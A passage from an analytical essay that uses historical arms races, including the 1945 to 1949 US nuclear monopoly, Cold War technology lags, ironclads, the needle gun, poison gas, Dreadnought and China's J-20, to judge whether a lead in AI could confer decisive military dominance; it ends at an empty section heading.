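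The American hypersonic programme suggests which problems superintelligence could solve quickly. The GAO found that the missile factory's work instructions read like engineering specifications and were too complicated for workers who had just left school. An AI system could rewrite them in minutes. The contaminated heat-resistant coating and missing parts that have also held up production might take longer to deal with. New workers need about a year before they can work alone. Robots might eventually do their jobs, but someone would first have to build and install them.

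Geography and existing arsenals also limit what a lead in AI can achieve. An army invading Taiwan has to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, whichever side has the better AI. A discovery in another country doesn't by itself disable China's or Russia's nuclear missiles.

The leader's new weapons might also fail in unexpected ways. Weisiger argues that no strategy is unbeatable and that a military AGI would probably have blind spots, especially when first deployed, because today's AI systems make basic mistakes despite their impressive abilities. A determined enemy would look for those blind spots. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* agrees that countermeasures would make war a gamble even for the side that seemed to be ahead. But it grants that the gap could eventually grow so large that one side might dominate the other.

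AI might be easier to copy than stealth. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) contrasts stealth, which has a fundamentally military purpose, with AI, which comes largely from companies and universities. Governments could keep stealth programmes secret for years, but AI companies publish research and sell access to their models. This advantage for followers may not last, because a government might take control of the most advanced systems as they approached superintelligence.

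### Gradual progress and sudden effects

The Cipher Brief's article also objects that AI improves continuously, with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". The atomic bomb did have a clear threshold, because a country either could or could not make one explode. If AI progress is gradual, a rival a few months behind has only slightly worse systems.

Whether a rival can offset a lag in AI depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI's ability to do useful research doubles every year. A country with a six-month lead is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and the rival could probably compensate. If the doubling time shrinks to one month during an intelligence explosion, the same lead makes the country 64 times as capable. Progress is smooth in both cases, but in the second the gap is so large that the rival is almost facing a different technology.

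Gradual improvements can also have sudden military effects. Suppose an air-defence crew needs three minutes to identify an aircraft and fire. If the crew detects a stealth aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour from 50 kilometres away, it has 200 seconds, which is enough. At 40 kilometres it has 160 seconds and can't fire in time. Reducing the aircraft's radar cross-section by about 60 percent shortens the detection range from 50 to 40 kilometres, and that is a much smaller reduction than the ten-thousandfold one in the earlier example.

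So the lack of a threshold in AI research isn't a strong objection by itself. A better objection is that the leader has to use its advantage before the gap closes. Its rival is on the same path six months behind and will nearly catch up if progress slows for both of them, perhaps because they run short of computing power or have to wait for physical experiments. If the leader needs five years to build new weapons, rather than a few weeks to launch a cyberattack, the rival may have similar designs long before those weapons are ready.

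## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 achieved

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until 29 August 1949. Having the strongest weapon of the day was not enough for the United States to dominate everyone else. During the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and turned down the American plan for controlling atomic energy. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the American lead in AI is creating a similar period, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect".

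### Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons are different

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An army uses brute force when it seizes a city or destroys another army, and it succeeds if it is stronger than its opposition. A government uses the power to hurt when it threatens to cause pain so that another government chooses to give in, and the threat works best when nobody has to carry it out.

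In earlier wars, a country usually had to win before it could do much harm to the enemy's population. Germany could not reach most French civilians in the First World War without first breaking through the Allied lines. In the Second World War, bombers could fly over the armies, but with ordinary explosives they couldn't do enough damage quickly enough for the Allies to win without defeating the German army. Schelling argues that with nuclear weapons, a country can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its forces, even if it is losing the war.

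Schelling also points out that opposing strengths can cancel out, but suffering on one side does not reduce suffering on the other. If both sides can destroy each other's cities, the side with more bombs is still in danger. He makes an exception for a first strike that succeeds in disarming the other side, much as the faster of two gunfighters can survive by shooting first.

Schelling was writing in the 1960s, when both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s only the United States could do this kind of harm, which should have made its threats more powerful. But it had few bombs and could deliver them only slowly. Schelling thinks a nuclear war fought at one bomb a day would look more like terrorist guerrilla warfare on a massive scale than like a sudden catastrophe. The American war plan in force in early 1949 called for 133 bombs in about 30 days, which is four or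 five a day.

### Bombs, bombers and crews

The Department of Energy has since declassified the size of the stockpile. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
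| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

Very few Americans knew these numbers. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The arsenal was sometimes weaker than the table suggests. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman in April 1947, it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

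According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb, which weighed about 10,000 pounds. A single team would have needed over three months to assemble the 50 bombs the United States had in 1948. The bomb was too big to load in the ordinary way, so the crew lowered it into a pit, rolled the aircraft over the pit and hoisted the bomb in. Through most of 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 B-29 bombers that could carry it, all at one base in New Mexico. To attack the Soviet Union and return, they would have needed bases overseas.

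The crews weren't ready either. Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, in October 1948. In January 1949 he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

The stockpile grew much faster at the end of the monopoly, partly because tests in the Pacific in 1948 had proved designs that got more bombs out of the same amount of uranium and plutonium. American plants built 179 bombs between 1945 and 1949, 166 of them in the last two years. The United States tested a bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but it probably didn't have the 133 bombs its plan for a major war called for until some time in 1949, at best a few months before the Soviet test ended the monopoly.

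### What the Air Force could have done to the Soviet Union

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic attack would achieve. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General H.R. Harmon. In May 1949 the committee reported on a war plan called TROJAN, which involved 133 bombs according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020).

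*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that attacks on 70 urban areas would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though the Soviet Union could repair the damage unless more attacks followed. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, up to 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured. It predicted that the Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the country. Most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would be more willing to fight.

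The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired". Refineries would suffer especially badly, and the resulting fuel shortage would later slow the army and ground many of its aircraft. How soon this happened would depend mainly on how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored, and American intelligence had little reliable information about Soviet military stocks.

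These numbers are horrifying, but the Soviet Union had just survived worse. It lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and Germany occupied territory where around 40 percent of the population had lived before the invasion. The Soviet government kept fighting despite those losses, so it could probably have kept fighting after the attack planned in TROJAN.

The estimate was also generous to the bombers, because the committee was instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target. The Joint Chiefs were studying separately how many would get through. If Soviet fighters, bad weather and navigation errors had stopped a third of the bombs, about 89 would have arrived.

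The committee still thought atomic bombs were the only way to do serious damage to the Soviet war economy quickly, and that the advantages of using them early would be "transcending". It expected them to greatly reduce Allied casualties. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of this, but described the conclusions about morale as informed opinions on a controversial subject, and thought Soviet recovery would be slower than the 30 to 40 percent figure implied.

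The United States might well have won a long war, since few Soviet weapons could reach its factories, which were producing more bombs every month. But Soviet troops could have reached the Atlantic first. A Sandia National Laboratories history of the American weapons programme, in its chapter on the early Cold War, gives NATO 12 divisions in 1950 against an estimated 175 under Soviet leadership. Many of the 175 were far below full strength, but the imbalance was real. Truman would not have accepted a victory that began with the loss of Western Europe, so the monopoly did not give the United States decisive military dominance.

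### What the monopoly gained in diplomacy

James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, went to the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made jokes about the bomb and conceded nothing. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that this was deliberate, because Stalin thought the Americans would use the bomb more to intimidate him than to attack him and was determined not to look frightened. In Holloway's view, the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise.

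The United States found it hard to turn the bomb into influence in Eastern Europe. The Soviet army already occupied most of the region when the war ended, and communist parties took power there in stages, through arrests, rigged elections and pressure on coalition partners. In Czechoslovakia, the Communist Party took over in February 1948 without a Soviet invasion. No single step was serious enough to make a threat to bomb Moscow believable, and bombing Prague or Warsaw would have killed the people the United States wanted to help.

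The American proposal for international control of atomic energy also failed. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department committee asked readers to compare America's position as the sole owner of the bomb with its position some years later under a purely national policy. The committee favoured an international authority. Bernard Baruch took a modified version of the proposal to the United Nations that June. He wanted agreement in advance on how to deal with violations, and the United States would keep its bombs at first (*Liminal 1946*, 2013).

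The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy required the Soviet Union to accept inspections and give up its own programme before the United States gave up anything it couldn't quickly rebuild. Moscow called it a trick to preserve the monopoly. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. Either way, the monopoly didn't let the United States dictate terms, and it gave Stalin a reason to build his own bomb.

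The Berlin blockade is the best case that the monopoly achieved something. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. The United States and Britain supplied it by air, and in July Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, though newspapers treated them as atomic bombers. Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949.

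That same month, while the United States was hinting at an atomic attack, senior defence officials asked Truman to transfer the bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. He refused. According to a diary entry that Burr reproduces, he told them "this isn't a military weapon" and said it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

Soviet fighters harassed the transport aircraft during the airlift but did not try to stop them. The bomb may have been one reason. Another was that shooting down unarmed aircraft could have started a war with the United States, whose industry had just helped to defeat Germany and Japan. The monopoly had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. It may have limited how far he was prepared to go, which was useful but much less than dominance.

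The monopoly also saved the United States money. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million in 1947, and Truman could rely partly on the bomb to discourage an invasion of Western Europe. We can't tell whether Stalin would have invaded without it. He had a ruined country to rebuild and may never have wanted to invade.

### Proposals for preventive war

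Some people in the West wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately favoured a showdown while only the West had the bomb. Officials became more outspoken after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, for telling a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb facilities in a week if ordered to.

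NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It said that an atomic attack was unlikely to make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could probably overrun most of Eurasia anyway. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman thought it foolish to believe that war could prevent war. In 1954 his successor, Eisenhower, asked what anyone would do with a devastated territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

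It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from morality and how much from doubt that an attack would work. The difference matters for AI, because a weapon that could easily disarm a rival would remove the practical objections and leave only the moral ones. Both presidents still refused to attack in the 1950s, when the American arsenal had grown enormously, but this does not settle the question because the practical objections had changed. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs and could at least have destroyed cities in Western Europe.

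American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In 1945 many atomic scientists had predicted that it would take four or five years, and the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. A government that overestimates its lead has less reason to use it, and may learn only afterwards that the lead has ended. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft east of the Kamchatka Peninsula collected radioactive dust on its filters. A laboratory in Berkeley measured how far several isotopes had decayed, found that they had all formed at the same moment, and concluded that there had been an atomic explosion on about 29 August.

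### How espionage shortened the lead

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ted Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American one. According to *Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, security failed because officials cleared people without proper checks, accepted British clearances, relaxed travel restrictions and let staff discuss every part of the design at weekly meetings. Those meetings sped up the work but also let a junior employee learn how the whole bomb fitted together.

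According to the same history, the thefts are generally believed to have saved the Soviet Union three to five years, but no one knows for sure. Holloway's estimate is lower. He thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, partly because it had good physicists and its biggest problem was finding enough uranium, which the spies could not supply.

Even two extra years of monopoly would have mattered a lot, because the American arsenal was growing so quickly. If the monopoly had lasted until 1951, the United States would have ended it with 438 bombs and about eight times the total yield of the 1949 stockpile. With four extra years, it would have had 1,169 bombs and a working hydrogen device. Espionage therefore deprived the United States of the years in which its monopoly would have been strongest. If AI progress accelerates as Aschenbrenner expects,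 the theft of a model could likewise deprive the leader of the period in which its lead would be strongest.

### The shorter lead in hydrogen bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones, and engineers can make it almost as powerful as they like. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Nobody at Los Alamos knew how to build one. That December the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of using an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel, since chemical explosives could not compress it enough. The physicist Edward Teller proposed using the X-rays from the explosion to do this, and the two men wrote up the design in March 1951.

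The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. Its yield was about 10 megatons, more than the combined yield of the American stockpile in 1950, but it needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid and no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion and could have been dropped from a bomber in August 1953, but didn't test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. The American lead was about nine months or about three years, depending on which Soviet test counts. From 1954 the United States had a few emergency hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry, so its lead in usable weapons was probably under two years.

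Espionage can't explain why this lead was so short. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, and the British arrested him in February 1950, ten months before Ulam's idea. He had passed on early American thinking about fusion, but that approach turned out not to work. Soviet physicists seem to have found the successful design mostly on their own. They knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible and had a government willing to pay for it.

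The hydrogen bomb did not bring dominance either. Before the first test, analysts at RAND concluded that if both sides used atomic and hydrogen bombs against cities on a large scale, the result would be "national suicide for both sides". American war planners increasingly aimed to destroy the Soviet bomber force before it could take off. In the mid-1950s LeMay wanted to attack 954 targets immediately, including bomber bases, headquarters and weapons stores. Around the same time, a State Department official calculated that successful strikes would kill or injure tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union, whereas the Harmon committee had expected fewer than seven million casualties.

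### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Political scientists still disagree about whether having more nuclear weapons helps a government get its way. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are good for deterring an attack but bad for enforcing such demands, because they are a poor way to seize territory. Using them over a limited dispute would also bring so much condemnation that the target doubts the threat.

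Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He looked at 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its goals. In his account, each side raises the risk of war and hopes that the other will back down first. The side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a slightly higher risk, even if the war would be a disaster for both.

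The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits either theory. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Only Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include the monopoly, because Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The late 1940s fit their argument fairly well. But data on explicit threats can miss cases in which a government gives way to a nuclear power out of fear, before anyone threatens it. Kroenig studied only 20 crises, most of them involving the United States, so it is hard to separate the effect of warheads from the effect of being the richer and stronger country.

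### Which limits would recur with AI

The monopoly is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner than it first appears. In Schelling's terms, it gave the United States the power to hurt but not enough brute force to stop the Soviet army. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide that brute force by defeating armies and disabling missiles, which 170 atomic bombs could not do. If he is right, the leader would not need to persuade its rival of anything.

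The shortage of bombs came mostly from a shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium. Software has no such bottleneck, because a developer can copy a trained model as many times as its computers allow. A cyberattack might therefore be ready soon after the AI that designed it. Drones and missile interceptors would still need factories, so the leader could have an unmatched design but few weapons, as the United States did in 1947. However, the American shortage was partly a choice, because the country was demobilising and not in a hurry. A government that thought superintelligence would decide the future would probably build faster.

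A country with a lead in AI would probably also be unsure whether its attack would succeed. Nobody in 1949 knew how many American bombers would reach their targets, and the Dayton exercise gave little cause for confidence. The AI leader could not rehearse an AI-designed attack against a rival's actual missile forces, and it would have more to lose from failure than the United States did in 1949. Better simulations could help, but only if the leader knew enough about the rival's systems to simulate them.

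The biggest difference is that an AI leader would have to overcome a much stronger deterrent than Truman faced, which makes dominance harder. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs until 1949 and few ways to strike American territory, so it relied on its army's ability to take Western Europe. China and Russia already have nuclear missiles that can destroy American cities. Ferguson also reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model in six to 18 months, well short of the four years the nuclear monopoly lasted. His comparison is about a lead in today's AI, however, and a lead in superintelligence might give its holder much more power in less time.

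Political restraint is the least certain of the four limits. Ferguson thinks American self-restraint in the late 1940s was striking and doubts that Xi Jinping would count on it now. For Truman, restraint meant refusing to kill millions of civilians. A president who expected an AI to disable a rival's missiles without killing anyone would face a much easier decision, and might be more willing to risk an untested attack.

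## How long leads lasted in arms races between comparable powers

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, longer than most leads between the superpowers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union reached six technologies that both thought important. The second to succeed was between one month and five years behind, with a median of 20 months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be decisive. A lead of that length would be ordinary by this measure, and such leads have rarely let one great power dominate another.

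### Six Cold War races

Bostrom calls his estimates of the lags very approximate, partly because they depend on what counts as an equal achievement. The table gives his figures and adds the lag measured by another reasonable milestone where that makes a difference. The last row covers missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Bostrom's lag | Lag by another milestone |
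|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, to the first Soviet bomb that used some fusion |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
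| Intercontinental missile | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months | Soviet Union ahead by 15 months in long-range test flights |
| Multiple warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | |

Bostrom's dates are accurate, but half of the lags change a lot depending on which milestone is used. For missiles, the choice even affects which country counts as the leader. Bostrom counts from when each side had a missile in service, which puts the United States slightly ahead. But the Soviet R-7 made a successful long-range flight in August 1957, and the American Atlas didn't make one until November 1958. With the alternative milestones, the median lag falls to about a year.

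The Soviet Union got little military use out of its early lead in rockets. Its R-7 missile took most of a day to prepare for launch, and it built only a handful of launch pads. But after the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans feared a "missile gap". That fear led the United States to build faster. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had well over a hundred intercontinental missiles, several times as many as the Soviet Union.

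The American lead in multiple warheads lasted longer and had more effect. The United States roughly doubled its strategic warheads in the first half of the 1970s without building more missiles. But Soviet missiles were bigger, and once Soviet engineers had mastered the technology they could fit up to ten warheads on one of them. According to an American Academy of Arts & Sciences publication, putting multiple warheads on missiles in silos makes striking first more tempting, because an attacker can hope to destroy many warheads by using only one or two of its own. By the late 1970s American officials feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their silo-based missiles with a technology the United States had introduced. American submarines were still safe, so neither side had a disarming first strike.

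Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries might be a better comparison for AI than rockets, because they need no new factories. One of his examples is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. American academics found them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. GCHQ led by several years but made little use of its lead, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

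### French and British ironclads

In March 1858 France began building *Gloire*, a wooden warship with 12 centimetres of iron armour on its sides. Explosive shells could set an ordinary wooden ship on fire, and almost all of Britain's much larger navy was wooden. The French navy completed *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, in August 1860.

France completed its first ironclad in August 1860, 14 months before Britain completed *Warrior* in October 1861. Britain had ordered *Warrior* more than a year before the French ship was finished. France took no aggressive action against Britain during its lead, and for part of that time French and British troops were fighting on the same side in China. A single ironclad couldn't have protected an invasion fleet from the whole Royal Navy, but the British government was still alarmed enough to start building a costly ring of forts around its naval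 bases.

*Warrior* was also the better ship. It was over 60 percent heavier than *Gloire* and a little faster, and its hull was all iron. France had good designers but couldn't make enough iron to build most of its early ironclads with iron hulls. The French navy struck off one of *Gloire*'s two sister ships after only ten years. Britain had more shipyards and a larger iron industry, so it caught up quickly and then built more ironclads than France. New ships with guns in rotating turrets made *Warrior* obsolete within about a decade.

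### The Prussian needle gun

Prussia adopted the needle gun, a rifle that loaded from the rear, in 1841. A soldier could fire it about five times a minute while lying down. With a rifle that loaded from the muzzle, he might fire twice a minute, and he usually had to stand to reload.

No other great power followed Prussia for 25 years. By the end of that period the gun was hardly a secret, since Austrian troops had fought beside the Prussians against Denmark in 1864 and could see what it did. But hot gas leaked from the breech, the range was short, and many officers thought that soldiers who could fire quickly would waste their ammunition. The lead lasted so long mainly because rivals chose not to copy the weapon.

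Prussia used the needle gun in its war against Austria in 1866, which it won in seven weeks. At Königgrätz on 3 July, the Austrian army lost about 44,000 men, many of them taken prisoner, and the Prussians lost about 9,000. Austria had better artillery and a rifle with a longer range, but its infantry made massed bayonet charges that left it highly vulnerable to the needle gun. Better tactics would have saved many Austrian lives. Prussia also had a good general staff and used the railways well, so it is hard to say how much of the victory was due to the needle gun.

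France adopted the Chassepot, a rifle with a rubber seal at the breech and about twice the needle gun's range, less than two months after Königgrätz. By 1870 it had about a million. When war began that summer, the Prussian Guard attacked the village of St Privat across open fields and lost about 8,000 men, most of them within about half an hour.

Prussia and its German allies won in 1870 even though the French had the better rifle. Prussia had held that advantage when it won in 1866. The German railways brought more than 400,000 men to the frontier in about three weeks, while France had perhaps 250,000 there. Prussia had replaced many of its cannon since 1866, and its new steel guns outranged the French ones. France also had an early machine gun, but had kept it so secret that few officers knew how to use it. On 2 September Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan with a whole army.

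### Poison gas in 1915

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the Allied trenches. French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks choked or fled, leaving a gap about six kilometres wide. The German infantry advanced about three kilometres and dug in at dusk.

Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, saw the gas attack at Ypres as a trial and a diversion, and kept no large reserve ready to exploit it. The attackers were also wary of running into their own gas. With more troops they might have captured Ypres, though they probably wouldn't have won the war. Falkenhayn couldn't find out how well the gas would work without using it and losing the advantage of surprise.

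Two days after Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Canadian troops held wet cloths over their faces during the next gas attack. Britain issued crude cotton pads within weeks and chemically treated hoods by the summer. It first used chlorine at Loos on 25 September, five months after Ypres, and some of the gas drifted back and injured more than 2,000 British soldiers. Defenders didn't need to make chlorine to protect themselves from it, so the German advantage shrank long before the Allies had gas of their own.

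Germany had a longer lead with mustard gas, which it first used in July 1917. The gas burned the skin, so it hurt even soldiers wearing masks. France couldn't make enough to reply until June 1918, and Britain followed in September. Mustard gas caused terrible injuries, but Germany couldn't win the war with it despite a lead of almost a year.

### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain began building the battleship *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and commissioned it in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns while most battleships had four, and turbine engines made it faster than any of them. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, put its firepower at two to three times that of an earlier battleship.

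HMS Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, of which it had the most. Germany could now compete in a class of ship where the British lead was small. But Britain could not have preserved its old advantage by waiting, because Japan had already started a battleship meant to carry only big guns and the United States was designing one.

Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, in October 1909, almost three years after the British ship. Germany could have been quicker. According to Gilli and Gilli, its navy had known about the idea since 1903, but its shipyards kept working on old designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, obstructed turbine research and opposed more capable battleships because he feared that parliament wouldn't pay for them. *Nassau* still had piston engines instead of turbines. By 1910 or 1911,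 however, German companies were making turbines as good as the British ones, and Krupp's six-inch armour stopped shells about as well as eight inches of an older British type.

British ministers then overestimated how fast Germany was building. In 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, warned that Britain might have only 16 modern battleships to Germany's 13 by 1911 unless it built eight more. Britain built all eight. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* reports that McKenna expected Germany to have 21 large modern ships by the spring of 1912, when it actually had nine.

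Britain's lead over Germany in the quality of its warships lasted a few years at most, and its larger fleet protected it in the First World War. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnoughts and nine battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour, while Germany had 16 and five. Gilli and Gilli give hit rates of 2.45 percent for British heavy shells and 2.3 percent for German ones, although other counts put the Germans somewhat ahead. Germany sank more ships but could not break the British blockade.

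### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that Germany's quick success is a poor guide to the present. To copy a weapon cheaply, a country needs an industry that can already do most of what production requires, and access to the inventor's knowledge. Both conditions were fairly easy to meet in 1906. A country could turn its car factories and steelworks to making weapons, and a good engineer could often understand a machine by looking at it.

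Modern weapons have far more parts than earlier ones, and a small fault in one part can affect the rest. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. The F-22 stealth fighter has 1.7 million lines of code, and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch spoiled the stealth. Engineers learn much of what they need to avoid such faults by experience and can't fully write it down. This knowledge is also spread among thousands of people, so stolen blueprints leave out a lot.

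The best evidence that advanced weapons are hard to copy may be the trouble the United States has had in reproducing its own. It once needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because most of the people who knew how had retired or left. In 2017, only six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion.

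The brothers then compare *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22. China should have found it easier than Germany did, because its economy grew by more than 3,000 percent between 1991 and 2017 and its hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data that included designs for American stealth fighters. Yet China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service twelve years after the F-22, and according to the article it was easier to detect and had weaker engines. China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines in five years, and one of the engines exploded in a ground test. *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) adds that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

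The comparison makes the change look bigger than it was. *Dreadnought* took about two years to design and build, and Germany's first comparable ship came almost three years later. The F-22 took about twenty years, and the J-20 came twelve years after it. China was therefore faster than Germany relative to how long the original took to develop. The J-20 didn't yet match the F-22, so the real lag was longer than twelve years. But modern leads last longer partly because everyone now takes longer to build a fighter.

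### China since 2019, and replies to the argument

China has made a lot of progress since the article appeared. It began fitting Chinese engines to its production J-20s around 2021. It probably now has more J-20s than the roughly 190 F-22s that the US Air Force received, though the United States also has hundreds of F-35s. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, can take off from *Fujian*, an aircraft carrier that entered service in November 2025 and launches aircraft with electromagnetic catapults. The US Navy first put such catapults into service about eight years earlier. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft flew in public view, three months before the United States chose a company to build its next fighter.

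Gilli and Gilli argued that China couldn't catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it was bound to fail. Two decades of work on the J-20 fit that claim fairly well. But in 2019 they saw little sign that China would soon solve its engine problems, and it has done better than they expected. Nobody outside China knows how well these aircraft would do in a war. The Munich Security Conference (2025) reports that China's armed forces have almost no combat experience and still have trouble working together.

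Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, thought the brothers might be right. If they are, he wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019), the advantage of moving first may be growing, though most scholars had thought it was shrinking. He objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and patent law also hold followers back, and that the brothers say little about the arms trade.

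Spies gave the Soviet Union information on how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools weren't precise enough to use it. Gilli and Gilli cite this as proof that stolen knowledge isn't enough. In the early 1980s, however, the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, with controls from a Norwegian firm. The Soviet Union had been behind partly because of an export ban, and the American lead shrank when the companies broke it.

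Other writers still see an advantage in imitation. An article in China-US Focus argues that China can save money and build faster by copying American weapons, and might eventually overtake the United States, though it says backwardness only gives China the opportunity to do so. *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?* (Sims, Lee and Lee, 2025) goes further, but it measures national power as a whole, which is a poor guide to whether one country's fighter aircraft match another's.

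The argument has mixed implications for AI. If tacit knowledge is as important as Gilli and Gilli think, a rival that stole some research papers might still struggle to train an equally good model, and the leader would stay ahead for longer. But a thief who copied the finished model could run it without understanding how it was made, whereas a thief who stole a fighter design would still have to learn how to build the aircraft. The leader would also face the same difficulties in building new weapons. A superintelligence could design an aircraft quickly, but finishing it might still take years if thousands of small faults only show up in testing.

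### How far these cases can be trusted

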